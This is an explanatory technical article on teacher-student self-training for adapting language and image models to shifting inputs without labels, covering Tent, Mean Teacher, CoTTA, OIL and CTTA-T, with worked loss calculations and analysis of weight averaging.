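# Teacher-student self-training for adapting language models to changing inputs without labels

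## What problem does adaptation without labels address, and where did the teacher-student method come from?

Teacher-student self-training updates a machine-learning model while it is in use, on inputs that nobody has labelled with correct answers. It uses two copies of the model, called the student and the teacher. The student changes quickly as it is trained on each batch of inputs to match the predictions of the teacher, which changes slowly. Researchers developed the technique mostly on image classifiers and have more recently tried it on language models, which after release often receive text quite unlike their training text.

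Liu, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *CTTA-T*, built test streams in which a language model's inputs change after training. They trained XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model, to answer questions on SQuAD, a collection of questions about clean English passages. In one stream, the model then received Spanish, English questions with speech-recognition errors, questions full of typing errors, Chinese, and three more kinds of text. With its weights unchanged, it reached an average exact match (the percentage of answers identical to the reference) of 52.5% across the seven kinds. The hope behind adaptation without labels is that the questions alone, without correct answers, contain enough information to raise that score.

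### Weights, probabilities and gradient steps

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. XLM-RoBERTa has hundreds of millions of them. The output is a set of probabilities, one for each possible answer. For an image classifier, the possible answers are classes such as "cat" or "lorry". For a model that answers questions about a passage, they are the positions where the answer might start and end.

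Training compares these probabilities with a target, usually by computing the cross-entropy, −Σ q_c log p_c, where p_c is the probability the model gives to answer c, q_c is the probability the target gives to it, and the sum runs over all the answers. If the target gives one correct answer a probability of 1, the cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to that answer, which is 0.11 if the model gave it 0.9 and 2.30 if the model gave it 0.1. A gradient step moves each weight a small distance in the direction that would lower the cross-entropy. All inputs pass through the same weights, so a step taken for one question also alters the answers to others. The source model is the model after training on labelled data and before any adaptation, and θ0 denotes its weights.

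### The setting

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model learned from and those it now receives. In the stream above, the form of the inputs changes but the right answers don't, since a misspelt question has the same answer as a correctly spelt one. Statisticians call this covariate shift. The survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) covers only this kind of shift, as distinct from concept shift, where the same input comes to need a different answer. That limit seems right, because if the facts change and the questions don't, the questions contain no information about the change, and adapting to them cannot help.

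The survey also describes the conditions under which the model must adapt. The model receives no labels and has no access to the source data. As *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) explains, a developer may distribute a model without its training data to save bandwidth, protect privacy or protect profits. Inputs come in batches, and the model sees each batch once, usually with time for a single gradient step. It must respond immediately, so it cannot collect the whole stream before adapting. It gets no signal when the inputs change, for example from text with typing errors to Chinese text, and nobody resets its weights in between.

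In domain adaptation, the older approach, the developer has both labelled source data and unlabelled samples of the new domain, trains on both, and then ships a model that no longer changes. This doesn't work if nobody foresaw the new domain. Plain test-time adaptation trains the model during deployment but assumes a single, fixed shift in the inputs. In *continual* test-time adaptation, the domains keep changing, and the model starts each one with its weights from the previous one, including any damage from earlier training.

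### Learning from one's own predictions

Without labels, a model has little to learn from besides its own predictions. Training on those predictions is called self-training. *Pseudo-Label* (Lee, 2013) describes about the simplest form, in which the model picks the most probable class for each unlabelled input and trains on it as though it were the true label. A prediction used this way is called a pseudo-label. A hard pseudo-label names a single answer, as Lee's did, while a soft one keeps the whole set of probabilities. On handwritten digits with 600 real labels, adding pseudo-labels for unlabelled images cut a network's test error from 8.57% to 5.03%.

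A model's predictions contain nothing it didn't already have, so it isn't obvious that training on them should work. The new information comes from where the unlabelled inputs lie. Lee's explanation assumes that examples of one class lie close together, with sparsely populated gaps between the classes. Training on pseudo-labels pushes the probabilities for every unlabelled input towards 0 or 1, which is easiest to achieve when the boundaries between classes run through those gaps.

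Training on pseudo-labels can also reinforce a model's mistakes. Suppose the model gives the wrong answer to a garbled question a probability of 0.6 and the right answer 0.4. The pseudo-label is then the wrong answer, and the gradient step raises its probability. The same step shifts the model's answers to similar questions in the same direction, and the altered model produces the next round of pseudo-labels, a process called error accumulation. Lee's method guarded against this by including real labels in every update. In the basic version, it also gave pseudo-labels zero weight for the first 100 passes over the data and increased their weight gradually after that. A deployed model starts from good weights but has no labels to correct its errors.

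### Tent: adaptation with no teacher

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues proposed Tent, a method that uses neither labels nor a teacher. It lowers the entropy of the model's predictions, H = −Σ p_c log p_c, which is the cross-entropy formula with the model's own probabilities in place of the labels. Entropy is higher when the model is less certain. With two possible answers, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 give an entropy of 0.67, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.33, and complete certainty gives zero. If p is the probability of one of two answers, the derivative of H with respect to p is log((1 − p)/p), which is negative whenever p is above one half. So a step that lowers the entropy raises the probability of whichever answer the model already favors, even if that answer is wrong. This approach was reasonable because, on artificially corrupted images, predictions with lower entropy were more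 often correct.

Tent also restricts which parts of the network can change. Many image networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale signals using a mean and a spread. Tent recomputes those statistics on each test batch and applies gradient steps only to the layers' scale and shift settings, which make up under 1% of all weights. On ImageNet-C, a benchmark of photographs with added noise, blur and weather effects, this gave an error of 44.0%, against 49.9% for recomputing the statistics alone. On a harder shift, from handwritten digits to photographed house numbers, Tent increased the error from 71.3% to 79.8%, while a domain-adaptation method with access to the source data reduced it to 38.7%.

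A deeper problem with the objective is that a model can reach zero entropy, the lowest possible value, by giving the same answer to every input with full confidence. The formula includes no penalty for this. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues noticed that, for a single input, the model could simply put all the probability on the top class, and they relied on updating shared weights over a whole batch to prevent it. Sharing makes the shortcut harder to reach but does not rule it out. Han, Na and Hwang (2025), in *Ranked Entropy Minimization for Continual Test-Time Adaptation*, observed that entropy minimisation often ends with the model predicting one class for all images. *ZeroSiam* (2025) describes another shortcut, in which training inflates the raw scores behind the probabilities, lowering the entropy even if the ranking of the answers does not change.

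On long streams, Tent can collapse, meaning that its accuracy falls below that of the model before any adaptation. In *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, Wang, Fink and colleagues (2022) ran Tent through fifteen kinds of image corruption in a row on CIFAR100-C, a set of small images in 100 classes. Its error rose from 37.2% on the first kind to 90.4% on the last, where the unadapted model's error was 41.2%.

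On CIFAR10-C, the ten-class version of the test, Tent did worse without a signal that the corruption had changed. Its error averaged 18.6% when the experimenters reset it to the source weights at each new corruption, and 20.7% when they did not. Recomputing the normalisation statistics without any learning gave 20.4%, so without the resets Tent's learning did not reduce the average error.

Döbler, Marsden and Yang (2022) point out in *Robust Mean Teacher for Continual and Gradual Test-Time Adaptation* that frequent resets throw away useful knowledge. When a shift grows gradually, a model that has already adapted to the mild form produces more reliable pseudo-labels for the severe one.

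Liu and colleagues saw Tent's outputs drift towards particular classes on text as well. On the stream described at the start, Tent's exact match was 38.3%, about 14 points lower than the unadapted model's.

### From Mean Teacher to CoTTA

Tarvainen and Valpola (2017) introduced a better source of pseudo-labels in *Mean teachers are better role models*. They were training image classifiers with few labels and were concerned about confirmation bias, their term for the tendency of a model that generates its own targets to entrench its own mistakes. They therefore used a teacher to generate the targets and a student to learn from them. Only the student is trained by gradient descent. After each step, the teacher keeps most of its old weights and mixes in a little of the student's, so its weights are a running average of the student's weights over training. Some labelled images were used throughout.

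Wang, Fink and colleagues developed CoTTA, which uses the averaged teacher during deployment, when there are no labels. Döbler and colleagues describe it as the first method designed specifically for continual test-time adaptation. The teacher and student both start with parameters θ0. For each batch, the teacher produces soft pseudo-labels, the student takes a gradient step towards them, and the teacher's weights then move slightly towards the student's. The user receives the teacher's answer.

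Besides averaging weights, CoTTA averages the teacher's predictions over several altered copies of an input when the source model's confidence on that input falls below a threshold. The small-image tests used 32 copies, with changed colours, blur, flips and noise. The threshold matters because altering inputs on which the source model was already confident sometimes made the results worse.

The other addition, restoration, counters forgetting, the gradual loss of what the source model learned. After every step, each weight in the student has a 1% chance of being reset to its source value. Wang, Fink and colleagues credit restoration with letting them train all the weights, whereas Tent trains fewer than 1%.

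On CIFAR10-C, the unadapted model's mean error was 43.5%. With only the averaged teacher, it was 18.3%. Adding the altered copies lowered it to 17.4%, and adding restoration lowered it to 16.2%. Of that 27-point improvement, 23 points come from fresh normalisation statistics rather than the teacher. Wang, Fink and colleagues attribute the drop from Tent's 20.7% to 18.3% to averaging, but the two methods also train different sets of weights, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of averaging.

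Most language models are transformers, which mostly normalise each input separately, so they have no batch statistics to refresh and can't get the earlier 23-point gain that way. The CoTTA experiment closest to their situation took a transformer that labels the regions of street scenes and ran it through fog, night, rain and snow ten times. On the standard overlap score, where higher is better, the source model averaged 56.7, and refreshing the statistics lowered this to 52.0. Tent's score fell from round to round. CoTTA averaged 58.6 and did about as well in the tenth round as in the first. This lasting gain of 1.9 points is worthwhile, but much smaller than the earlier gain of 27.

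Ten rounds is also a fairly short test. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) extended the CIFAR10-C sequence to 100 repeats and found that CoTTA, which uses a moving teacher, performed worse than the alternative teacher tested beside it.

Nearly all of this work used images, and Maharana and colleagues still list language among the emerging applications in 2026. OIL, a 2022 method, had used a teacher and a student for question answering under a single fixed shift, but Liu and colleagues knew of no continual test-time work on language before their own. To run CoTTA on text, they randomly replaced and deleted tokens (words or pieces of words) in place of its image alterations. This is an awkward substitute because, unlike blurring a photograph of a cat, deleting "not" from a question can change the right answer.

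## What happens in one adaptation step?

Suppose a company has trained a sentiment classifier on film reviews and now runs it on restaurant reviews. It keeps a teacher and a student in memory, both starting from θ0. When a batch of reviews arrives, each copy gives every review a probability of being positive and a probability of being negative. The teacher's probabilities, q, become the pseudo-labels. The loss for one review is the cross-entropy between them and the student's probabilities, p:

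L = −Σ q_c log p_c

The software treats q as a constant, so the gradient reaches only the student's weights. The student takes one gradient step to lower the average loss over the batch. The teacher then absorbs a small part of the student's new weights:

new teacher = α × old teacher + (1 − α) × new student

In pseudocode, with η for the size of the gradient step:

```
teacher = copy(θ0)
student = copy(θ0)

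for batch in stream:
    q = teacher(batch)        # pseudo-labels, treated as constants
    p = student(batch)
    loss = mean(−Σ q_c log p_c)
    student = student − η · gradient(loss)
    teacher = α · teacher + (1 − α) · student
    return answers from q or p
```

The answers come from predictions made before the update, so what the student learns from a batch helps only with later batches. The program can therefore return the answers before it starts training. *Robust Question Answering against Distribution Shifts with Test-Time Adaptation* (Ye, Ding and colleagues, 2023) uses this order in its method, OIL. OIL also keeps the most recent batches in a small memory. When a new batch arrives, it runs a gradient step and a teacher update on every batch in the memory, so it uses each input more than once.

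### A worked example

One of the reviews reads "Hardly a dull dish on the menu." The teacher gives probabilities of 0.7 for positive and 0.3 for negative, and the student gives 0.6 and 0.4. The loss is −0.7 log 0.6 − 0.3 log 0.4, or about 0.632. If the student matched the teacher exactly, the loss would still be 0.611, the cross-entropy of (0.7, 0.3) with itself, so training can remove only the remaining 0.022, which comes from their disagreement.

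The gradient is simplest with respect to the logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. It equals the student's probabilities minus the teacher's, which is −0.1 for "positive" and +0.1 for "negative". A gradient step moves against the gradient, so it raises the positive logit and lowers the negative one. If the step changed each logit directly by 0.1, the student's probability of "positive" would rise from 0.60 to about 0.65. In practice, the step changes the weights, which in turn change the logits.

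If a weight is 0.500 in the teacher and 0.520 in the student after the student's step, then with α = 0.99 the new teacher weight is 0.99 × 0.500 + 0.01 × 0.520 = 0.5002, which closes one hundredth of the gap between them.

Real steps are far smaller than that. Liu and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00001 with AdamW, an optimiser whose first step moves each weight by roughly the learning rate. The teacher's first move is then about 0.0000001. The 16-bit number formats that many developers use to save memory cannot represent a change that small in a weight near 0.5, where neighbouring values are at least 0.0005 apart. Because of rounding, a teacher stored in one of these formats would stay at the source weights until the student had moved a long way.

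### Where the learning signal comes from

The example started with two copies that disagreed, but at the start of a stream the student and teacher have identical weights. If both process the same text in the same way, p equals q and the gradient is exactly zero. The student would then stay the same, and so would the teacher, because it averages two identical sets of weights. The same would happen on every later batch, so neither copy would ever learn anything.

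Tent avoids this problem because it differentiates through both occurrences of p in its entropy formula. When the prediction is (0.7, 0.3), the gradient on the positive logit is −0.18, which pushes the model towards "positive", whereas a constant target of (0.7, 0.3) gives a gradient of zero. A teacher-student loop with soft labels therefore needs some other way to make the teacher's prediction differ from the student's.

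Dropout is the least intrusive option for text because it leaves the review itself intact. It switches off a random share of the signals inside the network during a forward pass (one run of the model over an input). With dropout on in the student and off in the teacher, the student might well give a review 0.6 where the teacher gives it 0.7. The student then learns to reach the teacher's answer with some of its internal signals missing. Liu and colleagues do not state whether their student runs with dropout, which matters because their basic loss uses soft labels on unaltered text.

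Another option is to alter the input for one of the copies. Wang and colleagues altered the inputs to CoTTA's teacher, while Döbler and colleagues gave the student an altered version. In text, randomly deleting and replacing tokens can reverse the meaning of a review. The review above becomes a complaint if "hardly" is deleted ("a dull dish on the menu") or if "dull" is replaced with "good" ("hardly a good dish on the menu").

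The harm depends on whether the teacher or the student reads the edited text. If the teacher reads it, the pseudo-label is wrong, and the student learns to call a favourable review negative. If the student reads it, the student learns to call a complaint positive, and so to ignore "hardly". Averaging the teacher's predictions over many edited copies limits the damage, but a student that reads a single edited copy has no similar protection. Suppose each word has a one-in-ten chance of deletion, and losing "hardly" lowers the teacher's probability of "positive" from 0.7 to 0.3. The averaged label is then about 0.66, which is slightly less confident but still positive.

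A developer can also change the labels instead of the text. Sharpening raises the teacher's probabilities to a power above 1, such as 2, and rescales them to add up to 1. Squaring turns (0.7, 0.3) into about (0.84, 0.16). A hard label is the extreme case, (1, 0). With a hard label, a student that agrees with the teacher at 0.7 gets a gradient of −0.3 on the positive logit instead of zero. OIL uses hard labels, so it learns from the first batch even though its teacher and student start out identical. But hard labels discard the teacher's uncertainty. Unless a filter removes doubtful labels, a wrong label that the teacher gave a probability of 0.51 trains the student as strongly as a correct one it gave 0.99.

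The last option is to correct the predictions before comparing them. Ye and colleagues assume that the gap between the copies reflects the teacher's bias towards its source data, so they compute OIL's loss on p + (p − q) instead of p. In the worked example, this lowers the student's 0.6 to 0.5, which strengthens the push towards the label. The correction is zero when the copies are identical, so it can only amplify an existing difference. Removing the correction lowered exact match by about 0.4 points on average across their tests of the smaller XLM-RoBERTa model.

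Liu and colleagues' method, CTTA-T, corrects the teacher's labels. When the teacher is uncertain about an input, CTTA-T runs the teacher several times with dropout and weights each answer by how consistently it came up. It multiplies the teacher's probabilities by these weights and passes the products through a softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities. Because the products all lie between 0 and 1, the formula as printed gives a nearly flat distribution. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the label (0.7, 0.3) becomes about (0.62, 0.38), so the correction makes the teacher less sure of an answer it gave consistently. With 300 possible answers, no answer could reach 1%. Either the code differs from the printed formula, or the corrected labels mainly train the student to be uncertain.

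Even without any of these devices, the teacher and student seem to become different in practice. Döbler and colleagues tested a plain averaged teacher with soft labels on CIFAR10-C and got an error of 18.8%, compared with 20.4% from refreshing the normalisation statistics alone. The equations do not explain that gain. One possible cause is tiny rounding differences that the optimiser magnifies, but a developer would be unwise to rely on them.

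### Labels for a question about a passage

In extractive question answering, the answer is a stretch of the passage, so each question needs two pseudo-labels, one for the start and one for the end. For the question "When did the museum open?" and a passage containing "opened in March 1911", the hard pseudo-labels would be "March" for the start and "1911" for the end. Soft pseudo-labels would give some probability to other tokens too, such as "1911" for the start. Ye and colleagues compute the start and end losses separately and average them.

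Treating the start and end of an answer separately loses the link between them. Suppose the teacher assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of two dates, one in the second sentence and one in the ninth. The soft labels for the start and the end are each split between the two dates, so they don't rule out an answer that begins with the first date and ends with the second. Hard labels can go wrong too, because the most probable end may come before the most probable start. A program that extracts answers can reject such a pair, but the training loss as written would still use it as a target.

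Deleting tokens also shifts the positions of those that follow. If an edit removes three tokens before "March", every later position shifts by three, so averaging the start probabilities from several edited copies combines probabilities for different words. Replacing tokens keeps the positions but may overwrite the answer. Editing only the question avoids both problems if the program counts positions from the beginning of the passage, but it can still change the question's meaning.

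### The loss in Robust Mean Teacher

Döbler and colleagues saw the vanishing gradient as a flaw in the cross-entropy itself. Suppose a mild shift leaves the classifier's answers correct but less confident. Teacher and student agree, so the student learns nothing, and a slightly stronger shift may then push some inputs over the boundary between classes. Their method, Robust Mean Teacher, uses the symmetric cross-entropy, which adds a second term with the roles of the two copies reversed:

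L = −Σ q_c log p_c − Σ p_c log q_c

With two classes, the added term contributes log((1 − q)/q) to the derivative with respect to the student's probability p, where q is now the teacher's probability for the same class. This is negative when q is above one half, so the term makes the student more confident in the teacher's more probable class even when the student and teacher already agree. If both give the positive class a probability of 0.7, the gradient on its logit is −0.18, but it would be zero without the added term.

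That matches Tent's number, exactly so whenever the teacher and student agree. The symmetric loss restores the signal by bringing back entropy minimisation, but the teacher, which changes more slowly, determines which answer becomes more likely. If the teacher is wrong, the added term pushes the student further towards the wrong answer.

Döbler and colleagues also object that ordinary cross-entropy has an unbalanced gradient. When the student's probability is 0.99 and the teacher's is 0.6, the derivative with respect to the student's probability is about 39. When the two values are swapped, it is about −1.6. But training changes the probabilities only through the logits, and the gradients with respect to the logits are +0.39 and −0.39. The imbalance appears only on the probability scale, so the vanishing gradient is the main reason to use the new loss.

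Across five image benchmarks, replacing the ordinary loss with the symmetric one lowered the mean error from 43.7% to 41.8%, with improvements on all five. Neither version in that comparison used altered inputs, so the ordinary loss gave the student almost nothing to learn from. When the student was also given an altered copy of the input, the error with the symmetric loss fell only slightly further, to 41.5%. Döbler and colleagues' breakdown does not include the ordinary loss with altered inputs, so it does not show whether the symmetric loss is still useful when the student has another signal to learn from.

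### Which copy answers, and which weights change

Papers differ on which copy should answer the user. According to *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, it is usually the teacher, as in CoTTA, but in OIL and CTTA-T it is the student. The teacher is steadier, while the student adjusts sooner to a new kind of input. If the teacher is frozen, the student has to answer, because the teacher is still the source model.

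Döbler and colleagues use both predictions by adding their logits. In the worked example, this gives "positive" a probability of 0.78, higher than either copy gave alone. When the copies disagree between two classes, the combined prediction follows the more confident copy. On the same five benchmarks, this change lowered the mean error from 41.5% to 40.2%. It adds almost no computation because both predictions already exist.

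OIL trains all the weights, as CoTTA does. The original Tent trains only some of its weights, but Ye and colleagues trained all of them in their Tent baseline, so their comparison tests Tent's loss more than the complete method. Training fewer weights limits how far the student can drift. The teacher then needs its own copy of only those weights and can share the rest with the student.

### Memory and time

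The base version of XLM-RoBERTa has about 270 million weights, which take up 1.1 GB at 32 bits each. Answering questions without adaptation requires memory for only this one set. Training all the weights with AdamW requires five sets: the student, the teacher, the gradients, and two running averages that the optimiser keeps for every weight. CoTTA adds a sixth, the source weights, which it uses both for restoration and to check the source model's confidence. The six sets take up about 6.5 GB, not counting the intermediate results of each forward pass. For a model with 8 billion weights, they would take up 192 GB. Ye and colleagues list the resources needed to update large models as a limitation of the approach.

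Computing a gradient takes roughly twice as long as a forward pass. One adaptation step has a forward pass each for the teacher and the student and one gradient computation, so it should take about four times as long as answering without adapting. Training only the normalisation parameters saves more memory than time, because backpropagation still has to go through all the layers.

Liu and colleagues measured the average total time to adapt to and answer each input, on the base model and on a version with extra robustness training. Their comparison includes three methods without an averaged teacher: REM (the ranked entropy method of Han and colleagues), SAR and SoTTA. The last two add safeguards to entropy minimisation.

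| Method | Base model (s) | Robustness-trained model (s) |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| CTTA-T | 0.043 | 0.040 |
| SAR | 0.044 | 0.042 |
| SoTTA | 0.051 | 0.050 |
| REM | 0.061 | 0.062 |
| CoTTA | 0.196 | 0.200 |

CoTTA takes about six times as long as the unadapted model, which is plausible given the extra forward passes for its altered inputs. CTTA-T takes only 34% longer than the base model (0.043 s against 0.032 s), which is harder to believe as a measure of computation. The expected factor is four, and CTTA-T also runs extra dropout passes on uncertain inputs. Liu and colleagues also timed it without its label correction and filtering (0.036 s) and without the part that adjusts α (0.037 s). Together these savings come to 0.013 s, which is more than the whole overhead of 0.011 s and leaves no time for the student's gradient step. One explanation is that much of the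 base model's 0.032 s goes on work outside the network, such as preparing the text, which would make any method's percentage overhead look small. The percentage would probably be much higher on a system that spends most of its time inside the model.

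## Why does a slow teacher make adaptation steadier?

A slow teacher gives the student labels that change slowly, even when the student's own weights fluctuate. A single weight is enough to show how the averaging rule determines how much of the student's movement reaches the teacher, and with how much delay.

### The teacher as a filter

Applying the update rule n times gives the teacher's value in terms of everything that came before:

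teacher_n = αⁿ θ0 + (1 − α)(student_n + α student_{n−1} + α² student_{n−2} + …)

Each student value enters the average with a share of 1 − α, and every later update multiplies that share by α. The share halves after k updates, where αᵏ = ½, so k = ln 2 / (−ln α). This half-life is about 69 updates at α = 0.99 and 693 at α = 0.999.

Suppose the student's weight jitters around a fixed value, landing a random distance away after each step, independently of the step before, with variance σ². Variances of independent terms add up, each multiplied by the square of its share. Late in the stream, the teacher's variance is therefore

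σ² (1 − α)² (1 + α² + α⁴ + …) = σ² (1 − α)/(1 + α)

The square root of this is the typical size of the teacher's jitter relative to the student's, which is 7% at α = 0.99 and 2% at α = 0.999.

Suppose instead that the student moves steadily, by v at every step. The gap between student and teacher then settles at some size L. Each student step widens the gap to L + v, and the teacher's update leaves a fraction α of that. Because the settled gap stays the same, L = α(L + v), which gives L = vα/(1 − α).

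| | α = 0.99 | α = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| Half-life of an old contribution | 69 updates | 693 updates |
| Teacher's jitter, relative to the student's | 7% | 2% |
| Teacher's lag behind a steadily moving student | 99v | 999v |

Raising α from 0.99 to 0.999 cuts the teacher's jitter by a factor of about three but makes its lag ten times as long. The lag applies equally to useful and harmful movement, so averaging delays a consistent error but doesn't remove it. If wrong pseudo-labels push the student by v in the same direction at every step, then after 1,000 steps the student will have moved 1,000v, while the teacher will have moved 901v at α = 0.99 or 368v at α = 0.999. After 10,000 steps, even the slower teacher will have moved about 9,000v.

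### Where the real loop differs

These figures are calculated as if the student's jitter were independent from step to step and the teacher did not affect the student, but neither is true in the real loop.

Each gradient step starts from wherever the last one ended, so an accidental push is still mostly there at the next step. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA*, a study of training image generators, work out the consequences for noisy gradient steps on a bowl-shaped loss. If a fraction b of any displacement survives to the next step, the teacher's variance divided by the student's is

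(1 − α)(1 + αb) / ((1 + α)(1 − αb))

Setting b to 0 recovers the earlier formula, and *Training for the Model You Return* (2026) contains an equivalent result. Here b is 1 minus the step size times the curvature of the loss, so the small steps usual in deployment put b close to 1 for many weights. With b = 0.9, a teacher at α = 0.99 has 30% of the student's jitter instead of 7%, and with b = 0.99 it has 71%. At α = 0.999, the figures for the same two values of b are 10% and 30%, so the percentages in the table are best cases.

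The student also moves towards the teacher, because it trains on the teacher's labels. As a crude model, suppose each step closes a fraction k of the student's distance from the teacher, and one bad batch pushes the student by 1. The two then drift towards each other until they meet, leaving both permanently displaced by (1 − α)/(1 − α + αk). With k = 0.01, the displacement is 0.50 at α = 0.99 and 0.09 at α = 0.999.

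A slower teacher shrinks the lasting effect of each error, but some of it remains for any α below 1 because nothing in the loop pulls the teacher or student back towards θ0. Random errors then add up to a slow random walk instead of cancelling out. The errors may also stop being random. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* splits each student step into the part that true labels would have produced and an error caused by wrong pseudo-labels. The teacher absorbs these errors too, so they continue to accumulate through it.

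### After one bad batch

The delay still helps when the trouble is brief. Suppose the restaurant-review classifier receives a batch full of sarcasm and takes a bad step. If the student supplied its own labels, the damaged weights would label the next batch. A teacher at α = 0.99 takes in only 1% of the bad step at first, so its next labels are almost the same as they would have been without it. Training on them can undo part of the damage. But if the student does not recover, the teacher absorbs half the step after 69 updates.

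Sójka, Twardowski and colleagues (2023), in *AR-TTA*, say the averaged teacher has "added inertia" that prevents rapid changes in response to noisy labels. They did not test that effect separately, and their results for CoTTA show that adaptation can lower accuracy even with a slow teacher. They used batches of only ten images, which give a noisier gradient than larger ones. On ImageNet-C, the unadapted model scored 18.1%, refreshing the normalisation statistics alone raised this to 26.9%, and CoTTA scored 15.5%. CoTTA refreshes the statistics too, so the rest of its procedure lowered accuracy by about 11 points.

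CoTTA also did badly on a stream of 380,667 simulated driving images, where it scored 77.4%, compared with 85.1% for refreshed statistics and 93.5% for the unadapted model. At ten images per batch, the stream takes about 38,000 updates, or 55 half-lives at CoTTA's usual α of 0.999. That is more than enough for the teacher to absorb whatever the student has learned.

### Why averaged weights can predict better

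Slow-changing labels are useful only if they are mostly right, and Tarvainen and Valpola designed Mean Teacher mainly to make the labels more accurate. They started from the Π model, in which one network processes each image twice with different random noise and learns to give the same output both times. An extension called Temporal Ensembling replaced one of the two outputs with a running average of past predictions for that image. This average changes only when the network sees the image again, so the method does not suit a stream in which each input appears once. Mean Teacher averages the network's weights instead, so every training step affects the targets for all images, including new ones.

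In the tests on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, each batch had one labelled image and 99 unlabelled ones. The student learned from the true label and from the squared difference between its probabilities and the teacher's. Tarvainen and Valpola phased in the squared-difference term over the first 40,000 steps. They set α to 0.99 during those steps, so that the student's poor early weights would soon have little effect on the teacher, and then raised it to 0.999. The table gives test errors in per cent, including results on CIFAR-10.

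| Images and number of labels | Labels only | Π model | Mean Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 250 | 27.77 | 9.69 | 4.35 |
| SVHN, 1,000 | 12.32 | 4.95 | 3.95 |
| SVHN, all 73,257 | 2.75 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 | 46.43 | 27.36 | 21.55 |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 | 20.66 | 13.20 | 12.31 |

The averaged teacher helped most when labels were scarce. Tarvainen and Valpola explain that a better teacher improves the student, whose weights then improve the teacher. When they kept the averaged teacher but didn't use it to train the student, learning was slower.

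Mean Teacher's advantage depended on altering the images. Without alterations, the error on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels was 17.74% for Mean Teacher and 17.08% for the Π model. That is a concern for text, which is harder to alter without changing its meaning. Mean Teacher's student was also corrected by true labels, which a deployed model lacks.

Later work explains why an average of weights can perform better than the weights themselves. With a fixed step size and noisy gradients, training never settles at the lowest point of the loss. *Through the River* (Song, Baek and colleagues, 2025) compares the loss to a river valley with steep sides and a gently sloping floor. Training bounces between the sides while moving slowly along the floor, and averaging cancels the bouncing but keeps the progress. The formula with b is consistent with this, since b is smaller where the loss is steep and averaging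 therefore removes more of the bouncing there. Along the flat floor, b is close to 1 and the average mostly trails behind the current weights.

*When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (Ajroldi, Orvieto and Geiping, 2025) tested weight averaging on seven tasks, including translation and speech recognition. The averaged weights needed about 78% as many steps as ordinary training to reach a target score. The gains in final accuracy were small but consistent. Averaging over about 1% of the training run worked best, and much longer windows reduced the benefit.

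When the teacher is an average of the model's weights, its quality early in training matters more than its final score. Morales-Brotons, Vogels and Hendrikx (2024), in *Exponential Moving Average of Weights in Deep Learning*, found that averaged image classifiers performed well after only a few passes over the data, while the ordinary weights were still noisy. They also tried copying the average back into the model during training, but noisy steps soon undid the improvement. The average is therefore more useful as a source of labels. Very slow averages failed in networks with batch normalisation unless the experimenters recomputed the normalisation statistics, but most language models avoid this problem because they don't use batch normalisation.

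In *EMA Without the Lag*, Block and Zhang (2025) found that averaging the weights during language-model fine-tuning makes training smoother but slows progress, the same tradeoff as in the filter calculation. Their remedy adds back a shrinking fraction of the distance the weights have moved since the start, which improved results on labelled data. It would be risky during adaptation without labels, because some of that distance comes from wrong pseudo-labels, and the lag limits their effect.

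All these studies trained on targets that did not depend on the model's changing predictions. Averaging moves the weights towards a minimum of the loss, but the labels determine where that minimum is. If the pseudo-labels are consistently wrong, the average settles towards the wrong place. Hu and colleagues prove that the average can be offset from the minimum even when the gradient is unbiased. If the loss is asymmetric around the minimum, the weights spend more time on one side, so their average falls on that side too.

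Averaging also has little effect at the start of a stream, when every copy is close to θ0. Döbler and colleagues therefore trained the student and teacher on 50,000 source images before deployment, which helps only if the developer still has source data. Even later in the stream, averaging may improve accuracy little. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework* found a small gap between an averaged teacher and its student. In deployment, averaging probably helps more by making the labels steadier than by improving accuracy.

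### Why small shifts are easier than one large jump

The reliability of the labels also depends on how much the inputs change at each step. *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Kumar, Ma and Liang, 2020) analysed self-training on a series of domains, each a little further from the source. The current model labels inputs from the next domain, a new model trains on those labels, and the process repeats.

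Suppose a straight boundary separates two classes and every example is at least a margin γ away from it. If every example then moves by less than γ, none can cross the boundary, so the old classifier still labels them all correctly. Training on those labels moves the boundary back to a safe distance from both classes before the next shift. If the examples moved the whole way at once, many could cross, and the new classifier would learn their wrong labels. Kumar and colleagues construct a case in which a perfect source classifier gets every example wrong after two such small shifts, and self-training directly on the final domain does not help.

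Their theorem covers classifiers that are not perfect. It assumes that the proportions of the classes stay fixed, that some linear classifier does well on each domain with margin γ, and that no example moves further than ρ between domains, where ρ is less than γ. The loss runs from 0 to 1 and also penalises examples that are too close to the boundary. After one shift, with high probability, the new loss is at most

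2/(1 − ρ/γ) × old loss + best achievable loss + sampling error

The sampling error shrinks as the number of unlabelled examples grows. The first term is more worrying because it multiplies the old loss by at least 2 at each shift. If examples move by half the margin, the factor is 4. For a source loss of 0.1%, Kumar and colleagues' bound for a series of shifts is then 26% after three shifts and more than 100% after four, ignoring sampling error.

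Kumar and colleagues give examples in which the loss does grow exponentially, even with unlimited unlabelled data, so this growth isn't just a weakness of the proof. Under stronger assumptions, they show that self-training with unlimited data recovers the best classifier after every shift. These assumptions are that each class forms a round Gaussian cloud, the shifts are small enough and the starting classifier is nearly optimal.

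In experiments, self-training worked much better when the model adapted through a series of gradual shifts. In one test, a model classified school portraits by gender, with labels only for the oldest photographs, from 1905 to 1935. On photographs from 1969 to 1973, the model scored 75% before self-training, 77% after self-training directly on those photographs, and 84% after working through the intervening years in order. On handwritten digits rotated by up to 60 degrees, the scores were 32%, 33% and 88%, in the same order. Pooling all the unlabelled digits without regard to order gave 38%.

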